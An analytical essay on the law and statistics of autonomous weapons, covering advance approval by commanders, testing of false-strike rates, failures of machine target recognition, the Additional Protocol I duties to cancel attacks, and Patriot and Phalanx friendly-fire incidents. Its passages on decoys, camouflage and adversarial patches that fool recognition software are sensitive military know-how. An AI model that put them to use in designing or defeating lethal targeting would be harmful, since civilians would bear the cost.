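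Devitt suggests nine kinds of content for the directive. It would describe the weapon, the conditions it needs, the missions it may carry out and the legal rules that apply. It would state the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and who is responsible for which parts of the weapon's behaviour. It would also cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged weapons, and the records needed for a later investigation.

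For Case A, a directive could go beyond the basic limits. If intelligence reports two radars in the sector, for example, the directive could require the munition to abandon the search if it receives matching signals from five different places. Five sources would suggest that the enemy has set up decoys or that the intelligence is wrong, and in either case the commander's reasons for launching no longer hold.

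Medicine also provides the strongest reason for doubt, which Devitt raises herself. Much evidence shows that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Conditions near the end of life change quickly, and patients find it very hard to discuss every situation that might arise. War is at least as hard to foresee. Devitt answers that people can restrict a machine to the few functions they can plan for. This is more convincing for a munition that can do one thing in one sector than for a swarm in a city.

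Devitt also draws on the rule that a patient's consent counts only if the patient has been properly informed. By analogy, a commander who receives partial information has not really agreed to what the weapon may do. A report that the weapon made no false strikes in testing could be partial information, because the strength of that evidence depends on how many tests there were.

### What 300 clean trials prove

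The figures for Case A from here on are illustrative. Suppose testers expose the munition 300 times to look-alikes, meaning harmless transmitters (such as weather radars) whose signals resemble those of the enemy's air-defence radar. The munition never tries to strike one.

The true rate of false strikes could still be above zero. If the munition has a chance *p* of striking any look-alike it meets, and each trial is independent of the others, the chance of 300 clean trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. A common convention is to ask how large *p* could be before a result this good would happen less than 5% of the time:

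(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives 300 × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/300, or 1%. In general, the 95% upper bound on the error rate after *n* clean trials is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

The rule means that the trials cannot rule out the munition striking 1% of look-alikes, because a munition with that rate would still pass all 300 trials about one time in 20. The true rate may be far lower. Devitt recommends giving commanders a range, here "between 0 and 1%", instead of a single number.

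The one per cent upper limit applies to each look-alike the munition meets, so the risk of striking one grows with their number. If the munition would pass 50 look-alikes in the sector before reaching a real radar, the chance that it strikes one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰, which could be as high as 39%. With only five look-alikes, the upper limit is about 5%.

To keep the risk from 50 look-alikes below 5%, the commander would need to know that *p* is no more than about 0.1%. By the same reasoning, establishing this would take about 2,900 clean trials. At ten trials a day, testing would last nearly ten months instead of one.

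Each look-alike adds about 58 clean trials to the requirement. The commander can therefore get the same assurance with fewer trials by limiting the weapon more tightly. If the look-alikes are spread evenly, cutting the search area from 400 square kilometres to 40 reduces their number from 50 to five, and the original 300 trials are then roughly enough. But the munition will miss any radar in the other 360 square kilometres.

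Only trials with objects that resemble enemy radars count towards an estimate of how often the munition strikes the wrong thing. Testers would learn almost nothing about that rate from flying the munition over empty fields 300 times or showing it 300 real enemy radars.

### How many real targets are there?

The risk also depends on how many real radars are in the sector. Suppose there are two, the munition recognises a radar 95% of the time, and its false-alarm rate is 1%, the highest rate consistent with the trials. If it passed every radar and look-alike in the sector, it would match 1.9 real radars on average (2 × 0.95) and 0.5 look-alikes (50 × 0.01). About a fifth of its matches would be wrong, even though it classifies 95% of radars and 99% of look-alikes correctly.

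| Real radars in the sector | Share of matches that are wrong, with 50 look-alikes | Share of matches that are wrong, with 5 look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 21% | 3% |
| 1 | 34% | 5% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

These are also the shares of strikes that would be wrong if the commander sent enough munitions to strike every match. A single munition stops at its first match, so its strike is slightly less likely to be wrong. With two radars and 50 look-alikes, that chance is about 15%, assuming the munition meets them in random order.

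The bottom row of the table matters most for advance approval. If the radars have left the sector, every strike is a mistake, however good the munition is. The radars could easily leave between the order and the search. The longer the munition searches without finding anything, the more likely it is that they have gone and that its next match will be false, which is another reason to keep the search short.

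A false strike may kill no one, for example if the munition hits an unattended weather station, so the commander has to combine these percentages with an estimate of who is likely to be near each look-alike.

### When conditions differ from the tests

The calculation assumes that the look-alikes in the sector resemble those in the trials. Recent research on image recognition suggests how far performance can fall when that assumption is wrong. The figures below do not apply directly to the munition in Case A, which does not use images. They are more relevant to weapons that find targets with cameras or imaging radar.

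Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a neural network to identify vehicles in images from synthetic aperture radar, which can image the ground at night and through cloud. The main dataset contained 40 civilian vehicle models in five kinds of scene. The network correctly identified 96.8% of vehicles in new images of the scenes it had trained on, but only 22.8% in other scenes.

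This was partly because the network had learned to recognise the background. When training and test images came from the same scenes, it correctly identified 63% of the vehicles even after Shaya had blanked them out, compared with 2.5% by guessing. On an older set of images of ten military vehicles, it reached 73% with the vehicles hidden. When Shaya blanked out the background instead, accuracy in new scenes rose only to 30.8%, so most of the drop must have other causes.

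Accuracy also fell as the viewing angle moved further from those in the training images. In a separate experiment with less training data, it averaged 57% when vehicles were viewed from 15 degrees above or below the nearest training angle, and 26% at 45 degrees. Shaya then left ten of the 40 vehicles out of the training images for the test angle. With a 45-degree gap, the network misidentified about 90% of the images of those vehicles as one of the other 30. It had no option to label a vehicle as unknown. Shaya suggests passing an image to a human analyst whenever the angle is too far from the reference images. An autonomous weapon operating without human review would have to hold fire in those cases.

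These results show that a score of 97% can coexist with a score of 23%, and that someone who saw only the higher score would have no warning of the lower one. They don't give a rate of false strikes, because naming one of 40 vehicles is harder than telling a tank from a bus, and confusing two kinds of enemy truck might not matter.

Camera software has similar problems. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tested a general-purpose image model on military vehicles in three videos from Ukraine. It classified 81% and 88% of the vehicles correctly in two videos, but only 45% in the third. The researchers had not trained the model for this task, so a specialised one might do better. But if they had tested it only on the two easier videos, they would have reported an accuracy above 80%. They also point out that nobody can test such a model on every possible image.

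Simulated weather had a large effect in an earlier TNO experiment. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) covered parts of vehicle photographs with streaks of rain, specks of snow or solid shapes. One model's accuracy fell by 60 percentage points when rain streaks covered about 80% of the picture, compared with 22 points when solid bars covered about the same share.

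A weapon must also detect an object before it can classify it. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested eight families of freely available detection software on new footage from France and Norway. For small objects seen from the air, none scored above 10% on average precision, a measure that penalises both missed objects and false detections. The software had not been trained on military images, and the scoring was strict enough to penalise an outline that left out a tank's gun barrel. The researchers conclude that developers still need to train such software on military images, and they describe what counts as reasonable military performance as an open question that depends on the context.

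### Deception, updates and shared faults

Poor weather affects recognition by chance, but an enemy deliberately looks for ways to fool the weapon. A decoy that fools the munition once will probably fool it every time, and the 300 clean trials provide no evidence about that decoy. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that is 95% confident it sees an enemy truck when there are only cardboard cut-outs of wheels. The enemy made the cut-outs to match what the software learned, and the 95% measures how good that match is.

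Russian crews in Ukraine have painted trucks with zebra stripes to confuse drones that use AI to find targets, according to *Zebra Trucks*, a 2026 report by the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. An engineer interviewed for the report said that people can easily see through the disguise, but the software would need retraining on thousands of images of striped vehicles. The Russians could then change the pattern.

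Disguises like this mostly make a weapon miss its targets, which wastes a strike but does not endanger civilians. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) reports similar results at sea. Printed patches on the hulls of hostile boats made camera software miss about a fifth of the boats it would otherwise have detected, when the patches' designers had full access to the software. The patches never made the software label a hostile boat as harmless. Each test used only 33 to 37 images, and the study treats physical disguise as a more serious threat. Decoys are more dangerous to civilians because they draw fire. An enemy in Case A could put a cheap transmitter on a farmhouse roof to copy the radar's pulses.

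Software updates can also make old tests misleading, even when they improve the weapon. Van Woerden and colleagues adapted a general image model to military vehicles, which raised its accuracy on clear pictures from 56% to 88%. But the share of that accuracy it kept in simulated snow fell from 54% to 36%. Multiplying these figures gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30% before the change and 32% after. A commander who read only the results for clear pictures would expect a large improvement, but would get almost none in snow. Unless testers can show that an update left a function unchanged, they need to restart the count of clean trials from zero.

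The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose a commander launches ten munitions, each with a 1% chance of striking something it should not. If the errors are independent, the chance that five or more go wrong is about 1 in 40 million. But if all ten run the same software and the 1% comes from one shared fault, such as confusing a certain civilian radar with the enemy's, there is a 1% chance that all ten go wrong. The average number of wrong strikes is the same in both cases, but the shared fault makes many wrong strikes at once far more likely.

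Trials can share a fault too. If testers record ten transmitters 30 times each, they have 300 trials but only ten different look-alikes, so the upper bound for a new transmitter would be closer to 26% than to 1%. Shaya avoided reshuffling the vehicle images for a similar reason, since pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical.

### Why Case B is harder to bound

The limits in Case B are tight on paper, but the drone's target profile is a person with a rifle, so the software can recognise the rifle correctly and still select someone the commander may not attack. In Case A, almost anything that actually emits the signal in the profile is an enemy radar, so most wrong strikes would come from recognition errors, which testers can measure.

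Suppose 12 fighters and six armed civilians are in the strip, and the software never mistakes a tool for a rifle. It will match all 18 people, a third of whom are protected. More trials cannot lower that proportion, because the software is working as its designers intended. If the drone fires its four missiles at four of the 18 at random, it has about an 84% chance of attacking at least one civilian. Limiting it to one missile reduces the chance to 33%, which is still very high.

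Enemy deception makes this worse. Once the fighters work out how the drone selects people, they can hide their rifles in bags, while farmers keep carrying theirs openly. If only three fighters are still visibly armed, two-thirds of the matches are civilians, although neither the software nor the number of fighters has changed.

In practice the software would also make recognition errors. A person seen from a drone may be only a few pixels tall, and a rifle is smaller still. The detection software that Liezenga and colleagues tested did worst on small objects seen from the air, and they tested it only on finding people and vehicles, not on judging whether anyone was armed.

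The other limits are also weak here. A map can keep the munition in Case A away from farmhouses, which are fixed, but it cannot keep the drone away from people who may walk into the strip at any time. A directive of the kind Devitt proposes would have to describe the conditions in which the drone may operate, and the commander could not guarantee that those conditions would last half an hour. Under Thibeau's scheme, a weapon among civilians would be on hold, so it would need a link that the commander in Case B does not expect to have.

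Weapons that act without further human review may already be in use. Ukrainian investigators found object-recognition software in the wreckage of a Russian drone that reportedly chose its own target and killed three people, according to Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*.

The commander could make Case B more like Case A by changing the profile to something civilians do not own, such as a tank or an armoured personnel carrier. The drone would find fewer targets, and the commander would still have to consider who might be standing near those targets. But most of the drone's remaining mistakes would be recognition errors, which testers can count.

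## When does approval given in advance stop being enough?

A commander approves a deployment based on battlefield conditions at the time, which then change. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the objective is not military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. A pilot over the target may notice any of these things, but in Cases A and B nobody is watching.

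### The duty to cancel when nobody is watching

Article 57(2)(a) places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but Article 57(2)(b) doesn't specify who bears its duty. When Britain joined the protocol, it declared that this duty binds only people with "the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack" (reprinted in *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom*, 1998). On that reading, the duty binds no one once the munition in Case A enters its sector.

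This makes sense for a gunner, who cannot call back a shell. But if it were the only rule, an armed force could escape the duty by buying weapons without a radio link. The ICRC answers this with the rule on choosing weapons, arguing that using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse a commander from precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. If a munition with a working link could do the same job, the commander may have to use it. The jamming in Case A is a good reason to do without a link, while convenience would be a poor one. Cases between these extremes are open to argument because lawyers often disagree about what is feasible, according to the ICRC's online casebook.

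According to Bruun and colleagues, the states that want real-time human involvement rely especially on the duty to cancel an attack. This view has some support in the 1987 commentary on the protocol, in which the ICRC calls for "even greater caution" when attackers cannot see the objective because it is far away or the attack is at night. But the ICRC assumes that attackers will sometimes fire at things they cannot see, and caution can also mean preparing better before the attack.

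Germany instead holds that the weapon may lawfully deactivate itself. Jensen similarly accepts that the evidence for cancelling can come from outside the weapon or from its own sensors. Self-deactivation works only for changes the weapon can detect. The munition in Case A could break off if the radar stopped transmitting or its own navigation failed, but not if a van stopped beside the radar, because the munition senses only radio pulses.

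Jensen thinks every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, which is stricter than his general position suggests. He also accepts that some attacks, such as a missile launch, cannot be stopped once they have begun. These two statements are hard to apply together to the munition in Case A, which is both an autonomous weapon and a kind of missile. The experts at SIPRI's workshop disagreed on a similar point. Some thought developers must preserve the user's ability to cancel, while others thought a fail-safe was just one feature to consider when choosing a weapon, so a weapon nobody can stop might still be lawful in limited circumstances.

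The words "if it becomes apparent" fit the second view better. They require people to act on what they learn, but don't require anyone to keep watching. Customary law, which binds the United States and Israel, may be looser still. The ICRC phrases the customary duty as doing "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an attack. In a talk published by the IIHL (2021), a humanitarian law institute in Italy, a speaker from the Israeli military, giving a personal view, noted that states disagree about the exact scope and phrasing of the customary rules on precautions.

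### Constant care

Article 57(1) requires "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations, which can be read as including a duty to stay informed. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, argues that this requirement is binding in its own right, though some readers treat it as a preamble because its wording is so general. The next two paragraphs of Article 57 cover only attacks, but "military operations" include troop movements and manoeuvres before any fighting. Constant care therefore applies to the munition's flight, search and self-destruction, whether or not these are part of an attack.

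The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations that Jensen helped to write, interprets "constant" as requiring awareness of the situation throughout an operation. It adds that people who did not plan an attack must still take appropriate steps if they learn that the target is protected. Under this reading, a reconnaissance pilot in Case A who sees buses entering the sector has to report them. Headquarters may be unable to recall the munition, but it could warn the drivers by radio or hold back the next launch.

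Quéguiner also holds that if time passes between the decision and the attack, the attacker must update the information. Suppose the commander in Case A gives the order at noon and the munition reaches its sector at one o'clock. An operator can turn the munition back during that hour, so the commander should keep collecting intelligence throughout.

When a target appears too suddenly for a full analysis, Quéguiner says, attackers need a faster one based on criteria set beforehand. Every target in Case A appears this suddenly. He cites a Human Rights Watch report on the 2003 war in Iraq, which found that American forces usually assessed civilian harm fairly well for planned targets but not for emerging ones, which often led to disproportionate bombing. A commander who sets the criteria for an autonomous weapon has more time to think than the people who made those hurried judgements, but no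 human is there when the weapon strikes to notice if the criteria don't fit.

### Changes on the ground

The most obvious change is that **civilians arrive after launch**. The commander in Case A has checked the sector, but people walking at 4 km/h could enter it from 8 km away during the two-hour search. To know who might be in the sector by the end, the commander has to check 8 km beyond each side. That makes a square of 36 km by 36 km, more than three times the area of the sector. The margin would be far wider for people in cars.

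Approval given in advance can still hold when civilians arrive later, because a commander who allowed for some traffic on the road has already considered a strike with a car nearby. The approval is no longer enough when there are more civilians than the commander allowed for, or when they are in more dangerous places. According to the ICRC, this is most likely in and near cities. There the commander must also consider indirect harm, such as patients dying because a strike cut off a hospital's electricity. Such harm counts whenever and wherever it occurs, as long as it is reasonably foreseeable.

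Advance approval stops being enough when fighters surrender or are wounded, because the law protects them from that moment. Programming a weapon to recognise surrender is difficult because there is no agreed signal. The ICRC notes that Belgium and France regard a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada regard it as a request to talk. Wounded soldiers can also be hard to recognise, since they may lie unconscious or wave their arms in pain. The ICRC adds that a force using many weapons that cannot recognise these people might break a separate rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

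Approval given in advance stops being enough when the target's military value changes, because the proportionality judgement becomes outdated. Suppose the commander in Case A accepts some danger to a family in a farmhouse because 30 aircraft have to cross the sector at three o'clock. Half an hour into the search, a storm grounds the aircraft. Destroying a radar still has some military value, but perhaps not enough to justify the same danger to the family. Under the law, only a "concrete and direct" advantage counts in the proportionality judgement, which the ICRC takes to mean one that is substantial and relatively close, rather than hypothetical.

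Approval given in advance may stop being enough when headquarters learns something that removes the reason for a strike, but nothing changes in the sector the weapon is searching. Better sensors would not help the weapon detect this. In the extreme case, a ceasefire, an enemy radar looks exactly as it did before, but there may no longer be any reason to destroy it. Without a communications link to the weapon, the commander can only limit the problem beforehand. If the purpose is to protect aircraft due to pass by three o'clock, the commander could set the search to end then, or rule out any strike that would be acceptable only if the aircraft were really coming.

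### Changes in the weapon

Losing the link matters only if the commander's approval depended on it. The commander in Case A planned to have no contact, so jamming changes nothing. But suppose an operator in Case B was meant to watch the drone's video and stop it if families came out. The commander then approved only a supervised drone, so if the link fails, the approval does not cover the drone carrying on alone unless the commander has separately decided what it may do without the link.

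Advance approval can also stop being enough for **a weapon that learns after activation**. The ICRC says that a state must carry out a new legal review if learning changes how a weapon selects or engages targets, but no one can do that while the weapon is in flight. Bruun and colleagues report that several experts at SIPRI's workshop considered such weapons indiscriminate however a commander uses them. A few replied that learning could make a weapon more reliable if developers had tested and reviewed the learning itself before deployment.

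That reply is convincing for narrow adjustments. If the munition in Case A only tunes its receiver to background noise between two fixed settings, testers can try the whole range in advance. The reply is much less convincing if the munition can revise which signals count as a radar, because it may end up using a different target profile from the one the commander approved. An enemy who hacks the munition could also change the profile.

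**Several autonomous systems may interact** in ways that no one tested. Suppose ten munitions search the sector and share what they detect. One mistakes a weather radar for a target and sends the radar's position to the other nine, which fly towards it. Each munition has followed its programming, but testers who flew them one at a time would not have seen this.

The ICRC argues that commanders could know the behaviour of complex swarms only as a set of probabilities, and doubts that they could anticipate the effects well enough. It concludes that swarms based on machine learning would probably be unlawful in themselves. Probabilities alone cannot be the problem, since artillery officers also use them to estimate where shells will land, but those officers have measured how their shells scatter. Nobody can measure how a swarm will react to previously unseen enemy decoys that switch on automatically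 when it approaches. A commander could reduce the risk by stopping the munitions from sharing detections, though this would make them less effective.

### Which target, and what kind of target

The commander in Case A knows that the munition should strike an enemy air-defence radar, but not which one. The United States accepts this kind of uncertainty, as long as the weapon strikes only targets that fit its profile and stays within a set area. The experts at SIPRI's workshop disagreed about whether the user must also foresee when and where each strike will happen.

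Not knowing what kind of thing the weapon will strike is much worse, because the commander then cannot tell whether the strike will be lawful. Knowing that the target will be a person with a rifle would not be enough for the commander in Case B, because only some people with rifles are lawful targets. The commander has to know that the target will belong to a kind that the law allows them to attack. This is why the ICRC wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature.

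Knowing what kind of target the weapon will strike is not enough to judge whether the strike is proportionate. If the target is a radar, the commander can approve the strike without knowing where the radar will be, but only if they know that no likely position would make the strike excessive.

The workshop produced a list of what a user should know, which Bruun and colleagues set out:

- the categories of people or objects that the weapon could strike in its area and period of operation
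- the factors that influence whether and when it strikes
- anything in the environment that could affect how it works
- how and when the user can intervene
- the facts that bear on whether the attack is lawful
- the risk of malfunction and of misidentifying targets.

The identity of the individual target is not on the list.

Unpredictability can also have two sources. Technical unpredictability means the weapon may not perform as it did in tests. User unpredictability means the person in charge cannot foresee the weapon's effects, which also depend on the mission and the surroundings. The munition in Case A could work perfectly and still surprise a commander who did not know about a new weather station. More trials would help with technical unpredictability, and better intelligence would help with user unpredictability.

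The law does not require certainty about the profile or the sector, and it sets no maximum failure rate. But the 1987 commentary says that a commander who has even slight doubt about a target must get more information. The commander in Case A cannot act on new information after activation, so they must settle any doubt about the profile or the sector before then.

### Weapons that are indiscriminate by nature

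Customary law prohibits weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. The 1987 commentary gives the example of bacteria, because no commander can control where an infection spreads. This prohibition is separate from the ban on indiscriminate attacks, which concerns how a commander uses a weapon in a particular attack. Firing an ordinary artillery shell blindly into a town is an indiscriminate attack, but the shell is still a lawful weapon.

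Bruun and colleagues found agreement among experts that the prohibition on inherently indiscriminate weapons covers "predictably unpredictable" weapons, such as one that attacks everything that moves. They found much less agreement beyond that. Several experts thought that most of the legal restriction comes from the ban on indiscriminate attacks, because an autonomous weapon's effects depend so heavily on where a commander uses it.

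The ICRC wants a new treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It reasons that users cannot direct a weapon at a specific target if opaque software prevents them from foreseeing what will trigger a strike. The ICRC applies this reasoning both to the lawyers who review the weapon and to the commander who uses it.

The case is strongest for prediction, because the existing rule is about effects. Explanation seems less essential, since a commander may not know why a neural network recognises warships but may know from thousands of trials that it does, and may use it only in empty ocean. Explanations become valuable when conditions differ from the trials. For example, someone who knew that Shaya's vehicle-recognition network relied partly on the background would have expected it to do worse in new scenes.

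A ban would therefore have to specify how much explanation is sufficient, and for what use. Without a ban, states have a rule with no agreed standard of predictability, so each can decide that its own weapons are predictable enough. The ICRC argues for acting early because treaties have worked best when states banned a weapon before anyone fielded it, as with blinding lasers.

### Artillery, cruise missiles and sea mines

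Defenders of advance approval can reply that armies have always acted on old information. Jensen quotes the defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who observe that attackers have been unable to stop a projectile after launch since someone first threw a rock in anger. The law accepts shells and cruise missiles even though civilians may arrive at the target while the weapon is in flight.

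The important difference between a cruise missile and the munition in Case A is that someone chose the spot where the missile will land and could check what was there. If the missile's warhead is deadly within 100 metres, the planner has to consider about 0.03 square kilometres. The munition in Case A will also hit only one such spot, but it could be anywhere in an area nearly 13,000 times as large. The delay alone does not set Case A apart, because a cruise missile that flies 1,000 km at 800 km/h is in the air for 75 minutes, which is not much less than the two hours in Case A.

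The munition is safer than a missile aimed at fixed coordinates in one respect, because it dives only if something is sending out the right pulses. The missile will hit its coordinates even if the radar has driven off and a school bus has taken its place. The comparison with missiles justifies a delay between approval and strike, but it doesn't justify leaving the choice of target open.

Sea mines are a closer match, because whoever lays them doesn't know which ship will come or when. States accepted them in a 1907 treaty, with conditions. Unanchored contact mines had to become harmless within an hour of leaving their user's control, and anchored ones as soon as they broke loose. The treaty also forbade laying contact mines off enemy coasts solely to stop merchant ships, and required precautions to protect peaceful shipping.

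A 1980 protocol restricted landmines, and a stricter version in 1996 added requirements such as fences, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay active. Most states decided that these conditions were still not enough for anti-personnel mines, which are set off by a person's presence or contact, and in 1997 they agreed a treaty banning these mines altogether. The treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines.

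The 2008 ban on cluster munitions contains a precedent that favours Case A. It exempts some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each is designed to detect and engage "a single target object" and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation. These submunitions search for vehicles after release, and no human approves the individual target. The exemption shows that many states could accept this way of choosing targets for weapons that, like the munition in Case A, are meant for objects, carry few warheads and do not stay dangerous for long. It does not make every use of them lawful. The nearest precedent for Case B is the anti-personnel mine.

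### Case A over two weeks

The Harpy NG, a newer version of the Israeli munition, can search for up to nine hours, according to a source that Jensen quotes. Suppose a later model could land, listen for radars and take off again, and so stay active for two weeks. Suppose also that in any hour there is a 1% chance of a change that would make the commander's assessment unsound, such as families moving into an empty barn by the road. The chance that the assessment still holds after *t* hours is 0.99 to the power *t*:

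| Time since the assessment | Chance that it still holds |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 98% |
| 9 hours | 91% |
| 3 days | 48% |
| 2 weeks | 3% |

The hourly rate is invented, but if the real rate is near 1%, the commander can foresee at launch that the assessment will almost certainly fail within the fortnight. Advance approval is then not enough even by Schmitt's standard, which judges commanders by what they could reasonably expect beforehand.

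How fast conditions change matters more than how many hours the approval lasts. In a remote stretch of sea where the hourly chance of a change that invalidated the commander's assessment was 0.01%, the assessment would have a 97% chance of remaining valid for two weeks. On land, the commander could set the munition to go dormant after two hours unless it received a renewal, and could check the sector again before sending one. If jamming blocked the renewal, the munition would stay dormant. The force would lose some chances to destroy a radar, but the commander would not have to give an approval that lasted longer than the information supporting it stayed valid.

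### Case A with a refugee column

Forty minutes into the two-hour search, 2,000 refugees enter the sector on its only road, which is 20 km long. Suppose there is an even chance that the next radar to transmit is parked on the road, where it is equally likely to be at any point, and that the strike kills everyone within 100 metres. Each refugee would be killed if the radar were on the nearest 200 metres of road, or 1% of its length, so each has a 0.5% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 2,000 × 0.005, or ten, compared with 0.05 for the farmhouses.

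A single strike could also kill far more people than the average. If the column is 3 km long, a hit in the middle would kill about 130 people. The radar is still a lawful target and the munition is working as it did in the tests, but the risk is 200 times what the commander approved.

If the commander learns of the refugee column and can reach the munition, Article 57(2)(b) requires the commander to cancel or suspend the attack, unless destroying the radar is important enough to justify the much greater danger to the refugees. If the commander knows of the column but cannot reach the munition, there is no duty to cancel under the British reading. Under the duty of constant care, the commander must still do whatever else is feasible, such as warning the refugees to leave the road or asking an air-defence unit to shoot the munition down.

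If nobody notices the column, whether the commander broke a rule depends on what they could have foreseen at launch. If fighting had already broken out in a town just outside the sector, refugees were likely to be on the only road. The commander should then have either barred strikes within 100 metres of it, even though that would spare half the radars, or waited for a weapon with a link. But if a dam burst after launch and drove people onto the road without warning, the commander broke no rule, even though nobody who knew about the column would have given the same order.

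## What has happened when weapons fired without further human approval?

Cases A and B are hypothetical, and there are few real cases to compare them with. The best documented are from air defence, because armed forces investigate thoroughly when they shoot down an ally. Reports from the war in Ukraine are closer to Cases A and B, but the evidence for them is much weaker.

### Guns that defend ships and bases

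The crew of a ship armed with the Phalanx gun authorises automatic fire by changing a setting. If more missiles are coming in than the crew can handle, an operator switches on the automatic mode and the gun finds and hits them by itself, according to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. The gun's fixed position, target profile and short range limit what it can hit. An operator can switch the automatic mode off, but perhaps not in time to stop the next burst.

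About 40 militaries have used autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, according to ChinaTalk. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* cites the record of such weapons, including Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, as proof that they are effective and accurate. Their long service shows that armed forces find them worth keeping, but neither source reports how often they have fired automatically or what they hit.

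In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the American battleship Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar, as an Iraqi missile approached. A Phalanx gun on the nearby frigate Jarrett, in automatic mode, fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit the Missouri. A later Pentagon account of friendly fire in that war recorded no injuries. The Jarrett's crew had authorised the gun to shoot at incoming missiles, but its settings did not prevent it from firing at chaff with the Missouri behind it.

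### The British Tornado, March 2003

The Patriot air-defence system has two firing modes, as Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Only the automatic mode makes the Patriot an autonomous weapon. In both modes an operator can still abort the missile in flight. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who led the US Army's work on operator vigilance after Patriots shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

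On 22 March 2003 an American battery in Kuwait was guarding ground troops against ballistic missiles. Its rules of engagement also allowed it to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The software identified these missiles by their flight path and by the lack of a reply from an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) device, which answers radio queries automatically. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry, criticises these criteria as far too broad, because engineers had based them on anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than on those Iraq was known to have.

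A Tornado returning from Iraq matched the Patriot system's criteria for a missile as it began its descent towards its base. The airmen did not know that their IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its crew saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at them, checked for a friendly reply, got none and launched, killing both airmen.

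The crew could have stopped the engagement by waiting. They had about a minute to decide. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to engage early and trust the system.

The inquiry lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the causes. Here, "autonomous" means that the battery had no direct link to its headquarters, because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The Ministry of Defence's summary does not name the firing mode, but it describes a crew deciding whether to engage, which fits semi-automatic mode. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* likewise describes soldiers acting on a computer's recommendation. However, the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense,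 calls the Patriot's operating protocol in that war "largely automatic".

The Tornado shootdown is therefore best treated as a case in which humans approved the shot because they believed the software. The evidence is strong on everything except the operating mode, since investigators had the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and witnesses from both countries. The American investigation found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

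### The American F/A-18, April 2003

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a further check before any Patriot fired. They left the system in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby. Nothing could then fire until someone ordered a launcher back to ready, and that order in effect served as human approval.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot was killed.

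This is the clearest documented case of an autonomous engagement going wrong. The tactical director, who had forgotten or never known which mode the batteries were in, gave an order that unintentionally activated the weapon. Nobody decided that the Patriot should fire. The case shows that advance approval can't reflect a commander's judgement if the person giving it doesn't know that the weapon will then act.

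Operators could still have aborted the interceptor. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not doing so, but Hawley considers that recommendation unfair hindsight. He doubts the crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

His account of the mode is detailed, but he is not a neutral witness, since he had been warning the Army about automatic mode since 1992. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, US Central Command concluded simply that a battery had mistaken the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. The Defense Science Board cautions that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents.

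### What the Army knew about the Patriot

The Patriots also did what commanders had deployed them to do, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counts eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Including the two aircraft, American batteries made 11 engagements, and two of them (18%) were wrong. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same period, so the Patriots shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 sorties.

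Both figures are accurate, because rare errors matter a great deal when there are few real targets, as in Case A. The Defense Science Board observes that a largely automatic protocol would suit heavy missile attacks, but the Patriots in Iraq faced nine missiles in 30 days.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the Army's own operational tests had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but nobody told the people who trained the operators. Crews practised fixed drills in a culture of "trusting the system without question". The Army therefore had the knowledge a careful commander would have needed, but commanders deployed the weapon without acting on it.

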